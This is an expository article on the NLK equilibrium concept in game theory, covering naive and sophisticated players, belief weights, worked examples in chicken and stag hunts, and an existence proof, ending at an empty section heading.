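# Equilibrium with naive players: definitions, existence, and the meaning of the belief weight

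## Why put naive players and equilibrium players in the same game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on other people's actions as well as her own. In its central concept, Nash equilibrium, every player chooses her best strategy given what she expects the others to do, and those expectations are correct. People who meet a game for the first time often behave differently, so one family of models puts two kinds of player into the same game. A naive player follows a fixed strategy, usually a uniformly random one, and ignores everyone else. A sophisticated player chooses her best strategy given a belief that some opponents are naive and the rest are like her. Levin and Zhang (2022) worked out the clearest version in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* and named it NLK, after Nash equilibrium and the level-k model, the two older ideas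 it joins.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A game in strategic form consists of a list of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Levin and Zhang illustrate their idea with a version of the game of chicken, in which two players simultaneously choose Dove or Hawk. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

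| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 30, 30 | 20, 70 |
| **Hawk** | 70, 20 | 0, 0 |

A Hawk does very well against a Dove, but two Hawks get nothing. A player can pick one strategy outright (a pure strategy) or choose at random, with probabilities she sets (a mixed strategy). When chance is involved, she compares strategies by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

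Suppose the row player believes that her opponent will play Dove with probability p. Her expected payoff is 30p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 10p from Dove and 70p from Hawk. These are equal when p is one third. Her best response, meaning the strategy with the highest expected payoff given her belief, is Hawk if p is above one third and Dove if it is below.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one player is a Hawk and the other a Dove. In the third, both players mix, choosing Dove with probability one third. Hawk and Dove then give the same expected payoff, about 23.3, so neither player can gain by changing strategy.

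Two players who both play Hawk are not in equilibrium, but both may have chosen sensibly. If each expected the other to play Dove, each was right to play Hawk, and only their expectations were wrong. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) divide equilibrium into mutual rationality, which means that players best-respond to their beliefs, and mutual consistency, which means that those beliefs match what the others do. Two Hawks who each expected a Dove satisfy mutual rationality but not mutual consistency.

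Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in their survey *Strategic Thinking*, distinguish two ways people could arrive at correct beliefs. People who have played very similar games many times can learn what to expect, and both theory and experiments suggest that they tend to. People new to a game have to work out what to expect by reasoning. In many games that reasoning is long or circular, and Crawford and colleagues find it far less plausible than learning that people do this.

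### What first-time players do

An experiment in Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) shows the problem. In groups of 15 to 18, each person wrote down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone writes 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. Once everyone sees this, no guess above about 44 makes sense either, and the same reasoning repeats down to 0.

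In the first round the average guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Much larger samples give similar results. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports guesses from 31,793 people, mostly university students, who each guessed once. Their average guess was 32.2 and the median was 28.

In Nagel's experiment, a player who followed the argument to its end and guessed 0 would have lost, because the average guess was 36.73 and two thirds of that is about 24.5. To win, she needed to understand the game and to expect that many of the others would not act on the full argument. We cannot tell from the guesses alone whether a player failed to find the equilibrium or found it and doubted that the others had, and Camerer and colleagues allow for both. When the same group plays the game repeatedly, its average guess moves close to 0, as we would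 expect from the learning route.

Guessing games might be a special case, so evidence from other games helps. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 participants, who played 2,416 games with two strategies per player and got no feedback between games. They scored theories on a scale where random prediction gets 0 per cent and a neural network trained on the same choices gets 100. Nash equilibrium scored 24 per cent. A model in which people respond, with some error and risk aversion, to an opponent who picks at random scored 82 per cent. The error and risk aversion account for part of that lead, so the score doesn't measure the belief in a random opponent alone.

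Newcomers sometimes play close to the equilibrium. Camerer and colleagues point to games in which many players decide at once whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. Total entry comes very close to the equilibrium number even when people play only once. A replacement for Nash equilibrium has to account for these games as well as those in which newcomers miss the equilibrium.

### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

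In the level-k model, which Nagel and the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced in the mid-1990s, players still best-respond to their beliefs, but those beliefs need not be correct. Level 0 is naive, level 1 best-responds to level 0, level 2 best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game, Nagel starts from 50, the average of a random guess, so level 1 guesses about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15.

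Her data partly fit this pattern. In the sessions where the target was two thirds of the average, and in others where it was half, almost half of the first-round guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. This is only suggestive, because 22 is a good guess for anyone who expects an average of 33, whatever their reason for expecting it.

Camerer and colleagues had a complaint about the model. A level-5 player believes that everyone else is at level 4, though hardly anyone is, so her picture of the population is worse than that of people who think less. Their cognitive hierarchy model lets each level believe in a distribution over all the lower ones. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution with average τ,

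$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

and a level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her. She ignores her own group and everything above it, so the probability that she gives to meeting a player at some lower level h is

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{f(0) + f(1) + \dots + f(k-1)}.$$

Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. With τ = 1.5, about 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 2. A level-2 player thinks that 40 per cent of her opponents guess at random and 60 per cent are at level 1. In the guessing game she expects an average of 40 and guesses 27, whereas a level-2 player in the level-k model guesses 22.

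The difference is sharper in chicken. The table gives the probability that a player at each level assigns to her opponent playing Dove, and her best response, assuming that level 0 players choose evenly between the two strategies.

| Level | Level-k: expected chance of Dove | Choice | Cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5): expected chance of Dove | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Hawk | 0.50 | Hawk |
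| 2 | 0 | Dove | 0.20 | Dove |
| 3 | 1 | Hawk | 0.45 | Hawk |
| 4 | 0 | Dove | 0.39 | Hawk |

In the level-k model, each extra step of thought reverses the choice between Hawk and Dove. In the cognitive hierarchy model the switching stops, and every level from the third upwards plays Hawk. The population as a whole then plays Dove about 36 per cent of the time, which is close to the one third in the mixed Nash equilibrium, even though nobody above level 0 mixes.

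### An opponent who might be an equal

In both of these models, every player who reasons at all is certain that she has reasoned further than her opponents. *M Equilibrium* (2018) calls such beliefs "downward looking". *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) makes the same feature explicit in a formal treatment of beliefs, where each player is certain that her type is strictly higher than her opponent's.

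Levin and Zhang object that a level-k player never considers that an opponent might reason as she does. A Nash player assumes that every opponent does. Neither model can express the common state of mind between these two, in which a person suspects that her opponent may be choosing without much thought but would not be surprised if he reasoned as she does.

The sophisticated player believes that her opponent is naive with some probability and is otherwise someone like herself, who is equally able to work out a best response and holds the same belief about opponents. She is a Nash player if that probability is zero and a level-1 player if it is one.

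A level-k player can work out her choice from the bottom level up, because she only needs to know what the level below will do, and that never depends on her. A player who believes she may be facing an equal has to predict what that equal will do, which depends on what the equal expects from players like her. This brings back the circularity that level-k thinking avoids, and only an equilibrium condition can resolve it.

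Camerer and colleagues had tried letting players at each level recognise others at the same level, but left this out of their model for three reasons. It imposes consistency between beliefs and choices within each level, which they wanted to avoid. It also makes the model harder to solve, and it fitted worse on five data sets. The worse fit counts against the general idea, though perhaps not by much against Levin and Zhang's version, because Camerer and colleagues tested it in a model with a full hierarchy of levels, while Levin and Zhang's basic case has a single sophisticated type facing a single naive one.

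The new belief also doesn't cover everything a player might think. For example, she may suspect that her opponent reasons further than she can. In *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025) designed an experiment to look for behaviour that would reveal such beliefs. These beliefs fall outside both the level-k model and Levin and Zhang's basic case, in which a sophisticated player thinks her opponent is at most as sophisticated as she is.

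### Two numbers to keep apart

The belief weight, λ, is the probability that a sophisticated player assigns to facing naive opponents. The actual share, ρ, is the true fraction of naive players in the population. The two are easy to confuse because both are proportions of naive players.

Suppose a hundred people meet in pairs to play chicken. Twenty of them choose by tossing a coin, so ρ is 0.2. Each of the other eighty believes there is a 50% chance that her opponent is a coin-tosser, so λ is 0.5. The eighty choose their strategy based on λ, while ρ determines each group's share of the hundred choices and affects what the eighty actually earn. If thirty more people started tossing coins and nobody noticed, the remaining fifty would have no reason to change their strategy, though their average earnings might well change.

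Levin and Zhang allow λ and ρ to differ, so sophisticated players can be wrong about the population. An analyst who dislikes that can require the two to be equal, a case they call "full-equilibrium". Psychological research gives some support for a gap but doesn't settle its direction. In the false consensus effect, people overestimate how many others are like them, which for a sophisticated player would put λ below ρ. Levin and Zhang also cite studies that found the opposite bias, and one that found none. When they fitted both numbers freely to the choices in one experiment, the best fit was λ = 0.73 and ρ = 0.34.

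The belief weight can also depend on who the other players are. Levin and Zhang conjecture that science students might hold a larger λ when they play against humanities students than when they play against one another, even though the science students' own ability to reason is the same in both cases.

The analyst fixes a naive player's strategy, written σ⁰, in advance, and it does not respond to what others do. "Naive" refers only to this fixed strategy, not to the player's intelligence. Uniform randomness is the usual choice for σ⁰, largely for convenience, and Camerer and colleagues describe it as a placeholder. Crawford and colleagues regard the specification of level 0 as the main issue in defining a level-k model. In some games they prefer a level 0 who is drawn to whatever option stands out, or who tells the truth.

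Naive players need not exist. When researchers estimate level-k models, they usually find few or no people at level 0. Crawford and colleagues conclude that level 0 exists mainly as level-1 players' idea of other people. The cognitive hierarchy model, however, always includes some level-0 players because it assumes that levels follow a Poisson distribution. Crawford and colleagues note that this group also accounts for choices that would otherwise look like errors.

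Chicken shows how much believing in a naive player can matter even when there isn't one. Suppose two level-1 players meet, so that λ is 1 and ρ is 0. Each believes the other chooses by tossing a coin, and so expects an average payoff of 25 from Dove and 35 from Hawk. Both therefore play Hawk and get 0.

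## How is the equilibrium defined?

Sophisticated players try to predict one another, which makes their reasoning circular. Levin and Zhang deal with this by looking for a profile of strategies in which no sophisticated player would want to change her own strategy, given her beliefs about her opponents.

### The definition, symbol by symbol

The game has N players. Player i chooses from a finite set of strategies, Sᵢ, and uᵢ(s) is her payoff when the players choose the profile s. If anyone mixes, uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. The subscript −i means "everyone except player i". In position i, a naive player follows σᵢ⁰, which the analyst fixes in advance, and a sophisticated player follows σᵢ*, which the analyst solves for.

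The profile σ* is an NLK equilibrium with belief weight λ if, for every player i and every strategy sᵢ′ that she could choose instead,

$$\lambda\,u_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^0)+(1-\lambda)\,u_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;\lambda\,u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i}^0)+(1-\lambda)\,u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i}^*).$$

The left-hand side is a sophisticated player's expected payoff from her equilibrium strategy if her opponents play naively with probability λ and play their equilibrium strategies with probability 1 − λ. The right-hand side is her expected payoff from sᵢ′ against the same opponents. We only need to check pure alternatives, because the expected payoff from a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs from its pure components and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

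When λ is 0, the naive terms drop out, leaving the condition for Nash equilibrium. When λ is 1, the terms containing the opponents' σ* drop out, leaving a level-1 player's best response to naive play.

The actual share ρ does not appear in the inequality. Sophisticated players may misjudge ρ, but they are right about how each kind of player behaves. They all have the same belief weight λ. Levin and Zhang note that letting λ differ across players might fit data better, but would add parameters and make the model less transparent.

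### The transformed game

We can collect the two parts of the expected payoff into a new payoff function,

$$v_i(s)=(1-\lambda)\,u_i(s)+\lambda\,u_i(s_i,\sigma_{-i}^0).$$

The inequality above then becomes vᵢ(σ*) ≥ vᵢ(sᵢ′, σ*₋ᵢ), which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a game with payoffs v. So the NLK equilibria of a game are exactly the Nash equilibria of this transformed game, and anything we can prove or compute about Nash equilibria carries over, including the standard proof that an equilibrium exists. John Harsanyi had earlier used the same weighted average to choose among several Nash equilibria.

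In the rewritten game, the term λuᵢ(sᵢ, σ⁰₋ᵢ) depends on player i's own strategy but not on what sophisticated opponents do, so the naive players in effect add a fixed bonus to each of her strategies. Dividing v by 1 − λ leaves everyone's preferences unchanged and gives the original payoff plus uᵢ(sᵢ, σ⁰₋ᵢ) multiplied by λ/(1 − λ). This multiplier is 1 when λ is 0.5 and 9 when λ is 0.9.

In some games, the bonus doesn't change the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every choice does equally well against an opponent who picks at random, so all three get the same bonus. The equilibrium is the same for every λ below 1, so data from such a game would provide no information about the belief weight.

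### Chicken at every belief weight

In chicken, a player who faces a coin-tosser earns 25 on average from Dove and 35 from Hawk. Combining these averages with the original payoffs gives the transformed game. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the column player's are the mirror image.

| | Sophisticated opponent plays Dove | Sophisticated opponent plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 30 − 5λ | 20 + 5λ |
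| **Hawk** | 70 − 35λ | 35λ |

If a sophisticated opponent would play Dove, Hawk is better at every λ, so two Doves are never in equilibrium. If a sophisticated opponent would play Hawk, Dove is better when 20 + 5λ is greater than 35λ, or when λ is below two thirds. In that range, the two equilibria with one Hawk and one Dove are still equilibria, as in the ordinary game. When λ is above two thirds, the opponent is likely enough to be a coin-tosser who might back down that Hawk is better whatever a sophisticated opponent does, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose Hawk.

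When the belief weight is exactly two thirds, a player who faces a sophisticated Hawk is indifferent, so one Hawk and one Dove is still an equilibrium, as is two Hawks. Levin and Zhang group this case with the higher weights, for which two Hawks is the only equilibrium.

There is also a mixed equilibrium below two thirds. A player is indifferent between Dove and Hawk when the overall chance of meeting a Dove is one third. Coin-tossers contribute λ/2 to that chance. If sophisticated players choose Dove with probability p, they contribute (1 − λ)p. Setting the sum equal to one third gives

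$$p=\frac{2-3\lambda}{6(1-\lambda)}.$$

The probability that a sophisticated player plays Dove is one third when λ is 0, one sixth when λ is 0.5, and 0 when λ reaches two thirds. Coin-tossers play Dove more often than players do in the mixed Nash equilibrium, so sophisticated players compensate by playing Hawk more.

If λ equals ρ, the adjustment is exact, and the population as a whole plays Dove one third of the time. An observer who saw only this overall frequency could not distinguish this population from one in which everyone plays the mixed Nash equilibrium.

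The adjustment overshoots when λ is too high. In the earlier example of a hundred people, twenty toss coins, while the other eighty believe the chance of meeting a coin-tosser is one half. In the mixed equilibrium, the eighty choose Dove one time in six, so the population plays Dove about 23 per cent of the time. Dove earns about 22 against this population, and Hawk earns about 16. The eighty think the two are equally good, but they would do better to play Dove every time.

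### Three or more players

"Naive with probability λ" has a clear meaning when there is one opponent but can be read in two ways when there are more, and Levin and Zhang use both readings. They write that "each of the opponents" is naive with probability λ or sophisticated with probability 1 − λ, which most readers would take to mean a separate draw for each. Their formula, however, includes only two cases, one in which all the opponents play σ⁰ and one in which they all play σ*.

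The formula therefore describes a common draw, in which the opponents are naive together or sophisticated together. With independent draws, a player with two opponents, j and k, would also have to consider meeting one of each kind, and her expected payoff would be

$$\lambda^2u_i(s_i,\sigma_j^0,\sigma_k^0)+\lambda(1-\lambda)\left[u_i(s_i,\sigma_j^0,\sigma_k^*)+u_i(s_i,\sigma_j^*,\sigma_k^0)\right]+(1-\lambda)^2u_i(s_i,\sigma_j^*,\sigma_k^*).$$

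Under both readings, each opponent taken alone is naive with probability λ. The readings differ only in whether learning that one opponent is naive would change the player's belief about the other.

A stag hunt shows that this can change the answer. Three players each choose Stag or Hare. A player who chooses Stag gets 1 if both others also choose Stag, and 0 otherwise. A player who chooses Hare always gets 0.6. Naive players choose by tossing a coin. Suppose all sophisticated players choose Stag. The question is whether one of them would rather switch to Hare.

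- **Common draw:** with probability 1 − λ both of the others are sophisticated and choose Stag. With probability λ both are tossing coins, and they both choose Stag a quarter of the time. Stag is therefore worth 1 − 0.75λ, which is at least 0.6 as long as λ is no more than 0.533.
- **Independent draws:** each of the others separately chooses Stag with probability 1 − λ/2, so Stag is worth (1 − λ/2)². This is at least 0.6 only up to a λ of about 0.451.

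So with a λ of 0.5, the sophisticated players can all hunt stag under a common draw but not under independent draws. The gap widens in larger groups. If ten players all have to choose Stag, the upper limits on λ are about 0.40 for a common draw and 0.11 for independent draws, because a single naive player can spoil the hunt and independent draws make it very likely that there is at least one.

Independent draws can also make cooperation easier. Suppose instead that Stag yields 1 if at least one of the other two players chooses it, and that Hare yields 0.9. All-Stag is then an equilibrium for λ up to 0.4 under a common draw and up to 0.63 under independent draws. A player needs only one of the others to choose Stag, so Stag can fail only if both are naive, which is less likely when the draws are independent. If a player's payoff is a sum of separate payoffs from each opponent, as when she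 plays chicken with each of several people using one strategy for all of them, only the chance that each one is naive matters, and the two kinds of draw give the same result.

The better reading depends on what the sophisticated player is unsure about. Independent draws suit a player whose opponents come one by one from a large mixed population. A common draw is better if she is unsure about the group as a whole, perhaps because she doesn't know whether the instructions were clear or whether everyone else in the room has studied the game.

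Levin and Zhang use independent draws when they analyse a three-player guessing game. They consider a sophisticated player who meets one opponent of each kind, which their general formula rules out. This conflict doesn't affect their main applications, which all have two players. Anyone applying the concept to larger groups has to choose between the general formula and independent draws. The method of transforming the game still works with independent draws, but the new payoffs must average over every combination of naive and sophisticated opponents, and the influence of the naive players is no longer a simple bonus.

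### How should naive players behave?

The coin toss is also an assumption, and it depends on how the analyst lists the strategies. In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and Dove means swerving, which a driver can do to the left or the right. If the analyst lists these as two strategies with the same payoffs, a uniformly random player swerves two thirds of the time instead of half. The belief weight above which both players choosing Hawk is the only equilibrium then falls from two thirds to one half, although the situation the drivers face is the same. Nash equilibrium doesn't have this problem, because listing a strategy twice only splits its probability between the two copies.

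More generally, suppose naive players choose Dove with probability d. If a player's sophisticated opponents choose Hawk, her overall chance of meeting a Dove is λd, and she switches to Hawk when that chance exceeds one third. A low enough d reverses the outcome at high belief weights, because sophisticated players then expect so much Hawk from naive players that they choose Dove. This would happen if the analyst listed three versions of Hawk and one of Dove.

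Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, explain that almost everyone uses uniform play because it requires no insight into how a game works, so a researcher can apply it to any game. But they find uniform play implausible in many games. A uniform player is as likely to choose an option that always gives everyone a very low payoff as any other option, and it is hard to believe that other players would expect this of her.

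They used 13,863 choices from 142 games in ten earlier studies to look for a better model of the naive player than uniform play. Their naive player follows a weighted mixture of simple rules that don't require predicting what the opponent will try to achieve. The version built from yes-or-no rules used four: pick the strategy with the best possible outcome, the one with the least bad worst case, one that could lead to the fairest outcome, or the one that pays most if everyone does the same. When this mixture replaced uniform play, the level-k model, the cognitive hierarchy model and a third model with errors all predicted choices much better in games that weren't used for fitting. The fairness rule got the largest weight of the four, but nearly half of the total weight stayed on uniform play.

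In chicken, these rules select different actions. The best-possible-outcome rule selects Hawk, while the worst-case rule and the everyone-does-the-same rule both select Dove. The fairness rule doesn't decide between them, because two Doves get equal payoffs and so do two Hawks. The table shows how much the results depend on which of these behaviours the analyst assigns to naive players.

| Naive players | Naive chance of Dove | One Hawk and one Dove survive up to | Above that, both play |
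|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over Dove and Hawk | 1/2 | λ = 2/3 | Hawk |
| Uniform, with Dove listed twice | 2/3 | λ = 1/2 | Hawk |
| Uniform, with Hawk listed twice | 1/3 | λ = 1 | – |
| Uniform, with Hawk listed three times | 1/4 | λ = 8/9 | Dove |
| Always choose the best worst case | 1 | λ = 1/3 | Hawk |
| Always aim for the best possible outcome | 0 | λ = 2/3 | Dove |

A researcher could also let a computer learn the naive strategy from data. The neural network GameNet learned a description of naive players and then added players who respond to them. In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) prove that GameNet's supposedly naive part was flexible enough to predict an opponent's choice and respond to it. That would be a serious flaw in an NLK model, because λ would no longer separate naive play from strategic play.

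The replacement used by D'Eon and colleagues first reduces the two players' payoffs in each outcome to a single number, so it cannot both work out what the opponent wants and respond in its own interest. With strategic players added on top, the two networks predicted equally well, so keeping the naive part naive did not make predictions worse. Nor did limiting it to rules that Wright and Leyton-Brown had already proposed. The test for what counts as naive belongs to a line of work that includes *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018), which set out to establish which behaviours can serve as level 0.

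**Salient play.** Payoff-based rules can't favor one strategy over another when all the strategies have the same payoffs. In a hide-and-seek game, a hider puts a prize in one of several boxes and a seeker opens one. The boxes differ only in label and position. If naive players choose uniformly, every box gets the same bonus, and the NLK prediction is uniform play for every λ below 1, just as in rock-paper-scissors. Real players tend to choose some boxes more often than others. To explain that, the analyst needs to assume that naive players are drawn to a box because of its label or position. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a level-k study by Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri that took this approach.

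The analyst risks picking whichever idea of salience fits the data. To test for this, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, gave people the same labelled options in three games: one where they tried to match each other, one where they tried not to, and hide-and-seek. If naive play depends only on the labels, it should be the same in all three. Predictions based on this assumption failed, and Hargreaves Heap and colleagues warn that a model that reproduces the hide-and-seek data may well be a false positive. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that the test also assumed the same mix of reasoning levels in every game, which could instead be the false assumption.

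Salience can matter even where it makes no difference to a level-1 player. In the money request game of Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, each of two players asks for a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player gets 20 more if she asked for exactly one dollar less than the other player. Arad and Rubinstein took the highest request, 20, as the naive choice. A level-1 player asks for 19 whether she expects a naive opponent to ask for 20 or to choose at random. But sophisticated players all ask for 19 only when λ is at least 0.95 if naive play is uniform, and only when λ is at least 0.475 if naive players always ask for 20.

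**Truthful play.** In auctions, a bidder who hasn't thought about strategy might bid what she thinks the prize is worth, or whatever number she was shown. Levin and Zhang discuss an auction in which each of two bidders privately sees a number between 1 and 4. The prize is worth the sum of the two numbers, and the higher bidder wins it and pays the other's bid. If a naive opponent bids her own number, a player who beats her always makes a profit equal to the number the player saw. With a λ of 1, a sophisticated player should therefore bid at least 4 to be sure of winning. If naive bids are instead random and unrelated to the numbers, she should bid her own number plus 2.5, the average of the other number, so after seeing a 1 she would bid only 3.5.

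Naive opponents could also do a little reasoning. Levin and Zhang suggest deriving their play from the cognitive hierarchy model, so that a player at level m treats everyone at a lower level as naive and everyone at her own level as an equal. The Poisson mean τ then determines both the naive strategy and the belief weight, so only τ has to be estimated.

With τ = 1.5, a level-1 player has a λ of 0.4, and her naive opponents toss coins. A level-2 player has a λ of about 0.69. Her naive opponents in chicken choose Dove only 20 per cent of the time, since most of them are level-1 players who choose Hawk. In the mixed equilibrium, she plays Dove about 63 per cent of the time. If she had the same λ but expected her naive opponents to toss coins, she would always play Hawk.

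The equilibrium depends on how sophisticated players *expect* naive players to behave, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wright and Leyton-Brown review two experiments with guessing games. In one, Marina Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman paid people to choose quickly and then revise, and the quick choices did not differ significantly from uniform play. In the other, Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski read the messages that teammates sent each other to argue for a guess. Naive players' guesses did differ from uniform play, and the more strategic players' expectations of those guesses were very close to what naive players proposed.

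The second experiment seems more relevant, because the messages show what people expected of others, whereas a hurried choice may not be a naive one. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) also reports evidence against uniform play, from an experiment on the traveler's dilemma, a game in which each player names a number and gains by slightly undercutting the other. Few players started their reasoning from a uniformly random opponent, and they disagreed about what a naive opponent would do. Their disagreement is a problem for the basic NLK model, in which every sophisticated player has the same σ⁰ in mind.

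Levin and Zhang allow σ⁰ to depend on the context, but it is very important that the analyst fixes it before looking at the choices she wants to explain. In a two-player game with λ = 1, any strategy that is not strictly dominated is a best response to *some* naive strategy, so an analyst who chose σ⁰ afterwards could explain almost any choice.

### Dominated strategies

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents do. That other strategy also gives a higher payoff against any mixture of naive and sophisticated players, so a sophisticated player never chooses a strictly dominated strategy, whatever λ and σ⁰ are. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, she always defects, because defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating.

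Some cooperation can still come from the naive players themselves. If a share ρ of the population tosses coins, then ρ/2 of the population cooperates. But this figure doesn't depend on the size of the gains from cooperation, so it explains little.

Levin and Zhang acknowledge the limitation and give the example of an auction in which each bidder knows what the prize is worth to her and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding that value is never worse than any other bid and is sometimes better, but people bid more than their value, as John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin reported in 1987. Nash equilibrium permits some overbidding here, because one bidder can bid an enormous amount while the others bid nothing, and none of them can gain by changing her bid. NLK with uniform naive play rules out even this for any λ above 0, because a naive rival might make any bid, including one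 that would leave the overbidder paying more than the prize is worth to her.

The concept accounts better for players who worry that *someone else* will choose a dominated strategy. Suppose one player can take 0 for certain, or take a risk that pays 10 if her opponent plays Left and costs her 50 if he plays Right. Right is strictly dominated for him, so in Nash equilibrium he plays Left and she takes the risk. A sophisticated player who expects naive opponents to choose Left and Right with equal probability puts the chance of Right at λ/2. Her expected payoff from the risk is then 10 − 30λ, so she takes the safe option whenever λ is above one third.

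## Does an equilibrium always exist, and is it unique?

Chicken has an equilibrium at every belief weight, with three below two thirds and one above it. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium, whatever the belief weight and however naive players behave, but the number varies by game. Levin and Zhang state the existence result and refer readers to an appendix for the proof. In the preprint, that appendix instead solves the money request game, and it uses the existence result to do so. The missing proof is short, and it shows which parts of the definition matter.

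### Kakutani's fixed-point theorem

An equilibrium is a profile that is a best response to itself. If a rule assigns to each profile the set of all best responses to it, then an equilibrium is a profile that belongs to its own set, called a fixed point of the rule. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani proved that a fixed point must exist if the rule meets certain conditions.

We can see why in Chicken with a λ of 0.5. If all sophisticated players choose Dove with probability p, we can graph the best-response probability of Dove against p. Including the coin-tossers, the overall chance of meeting a Dove is 0.25 + 0.5p. When p is below one sixth, this chance is below one third, so the best response is Dove and the graph is flat at 1. Above one sixth, the best response is Hawk and the graph is flat at 0. At exactly one sixth, Dove and Hawk are equally good, so any mixture of them is a best response and the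 graph includes the whole vertical line from 0 to 1.

In an equilibrium, the best response must equal p, so the graph must meet the diagonal. They meet on the vertical line, where p is one sixth. If players could not mix, the vertical line would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap without touching the graph.

Kakutani's theorem extends this to any number of dimensions. The set of profiles must be closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains every mixture of any two of its members). Every profile must have at least one best response, and its set of best responses must also be convex. Finally, the graph must be closed, which means that if a sequence of profiles approaches a limit, and best responses to them also approach a limit, the second limit is a best response to the first. Mathematicians call this property upper hemicontinuity. As *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021)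 recounts, John Nash used the theorem in a one-page article to prove that finite games have equilibria.

### Two proofs for finite games

The short proof uses the transformed game, whose Nash equilibria are the NLK equilibria of the original game. Each player still has finitely many strategies in the transformed game, so by Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies.

We can also check Kakutani's conditions directly. If the others' sophisticated strategies are σ₋ᵢ, player i's expected payoff from a strategy τᵢ is

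$$V_i(\tau_i,\sigma)=\lambda\,u_i(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i}^0)+(1-\lambda)\,u_i(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$

- **A best response exists.** Player i has finitely many pure strategies, so at least one of them gives the highest payoff, and no mixture can beat it. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gets the same result from the general fact that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches a maximum.
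- **The set of best responses is convex.** A mixed strategy is a best response exactly when it uses only the best pure strategies, and a mixture of two such strategies still uses only those.
- **The graph is closed.** Suppose that each τⁿ in a sequence is a best response to the corresponding σⁿ, so that Vᵢ(τᵢⁿ, σⁿ) ≥ Vᵢ(sᵢ′, σⁿ) for every alternative sᵢ′. Expected payoffs are continuous in the probabilities, so the inequality still holds in the limit.

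Naive players affect Vᵢ only through its first term, the fixed bonus. This term can change which strategies are best, but it is linear in the player's own strategy, so it cannot make any of the three conditions fail.

The proof doesn't use the actual share ρ of naive players, so an equilibrium exists even if every player is certain of facing naive opponents and there are none. Players can also have different belief weights and different ideas of naive play, because the proof treats each player's payoff separately.

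If the players can choose from the same strategies and have the same payoffs, and naive players behave alike in every position, we can apply Kakutani's theorem to a single shared strategy, as in the picture of chicken. This guarantees an equilibrium in which all sophisticated players use the same strategy, which is useful when the players are strangers and have no way to agree on who will be the Hawk.

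### What if the belief or the naive play is not fixed?

In NLK, λ stays the same whatever happens in the game. Esponda and Pouzo's (2016) *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* studies players who choose among a limited set of beliefs, all of which may be wrong. In equilibrium, each player holds whichever belief best fits the outcomes she sees, and those outcomes depend on everyone's strategies.

This can violate the second of Kakutani's conditions. Suppose a player can bet that her opponent is naive, bet that he is sophisticated, or take 7 for certain. A correct bet pays 10. She considers only two belief weights, 0.1 and 0.9, and they fit the evidence equally well, so she may hold either one or spread her belief between them. Betting on a sophisticated opponent is a best response to 0.1, and betting on a naive one is a best response to 0.9. Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets is worth 5 whatever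 she believes, which is less than the safe 7. The set of best responses contains both bets but not the even mixture of them, so it isn't convex and the direct proof fails.

Esponda and Pouzo also require that, close to each belief players consider, there are others that give every possible observation a positive probability. Without this condition, an equilibrium may not exist. NLK needs no similar condition because its players don't fit their belief weight to the evidence.

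The irrational opponents' behavior can also vary. In *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022), each player puts some probability on an opponent who tries to make her payoff as low as possible. His behavior depends on her strategy, so he doesn't just add a fixed amount to the payoff from each of her options. Ganzfried instead proves existence by splitting each of two players into a rational half and a hostile half and applying Nash's theorem to the resulting four-player game.

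A closer relative of the NLK bonus appears in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025). Players in that model face random shocks to payoffs and are optimistic about how the shocks to different options combine. In the case Gui and Taşkesen study most closely, the equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a modified game, in which each player's payoff gains a term that depends only on that player's own choice probabilities. This term is curved, so the probabilities can shift gradually as payoffs change, whereas the NLK bonus is linear, so a sophisticated player can switch from always playing Dove to always playing Hawk at a single value of λ.

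### Independent draws and private information

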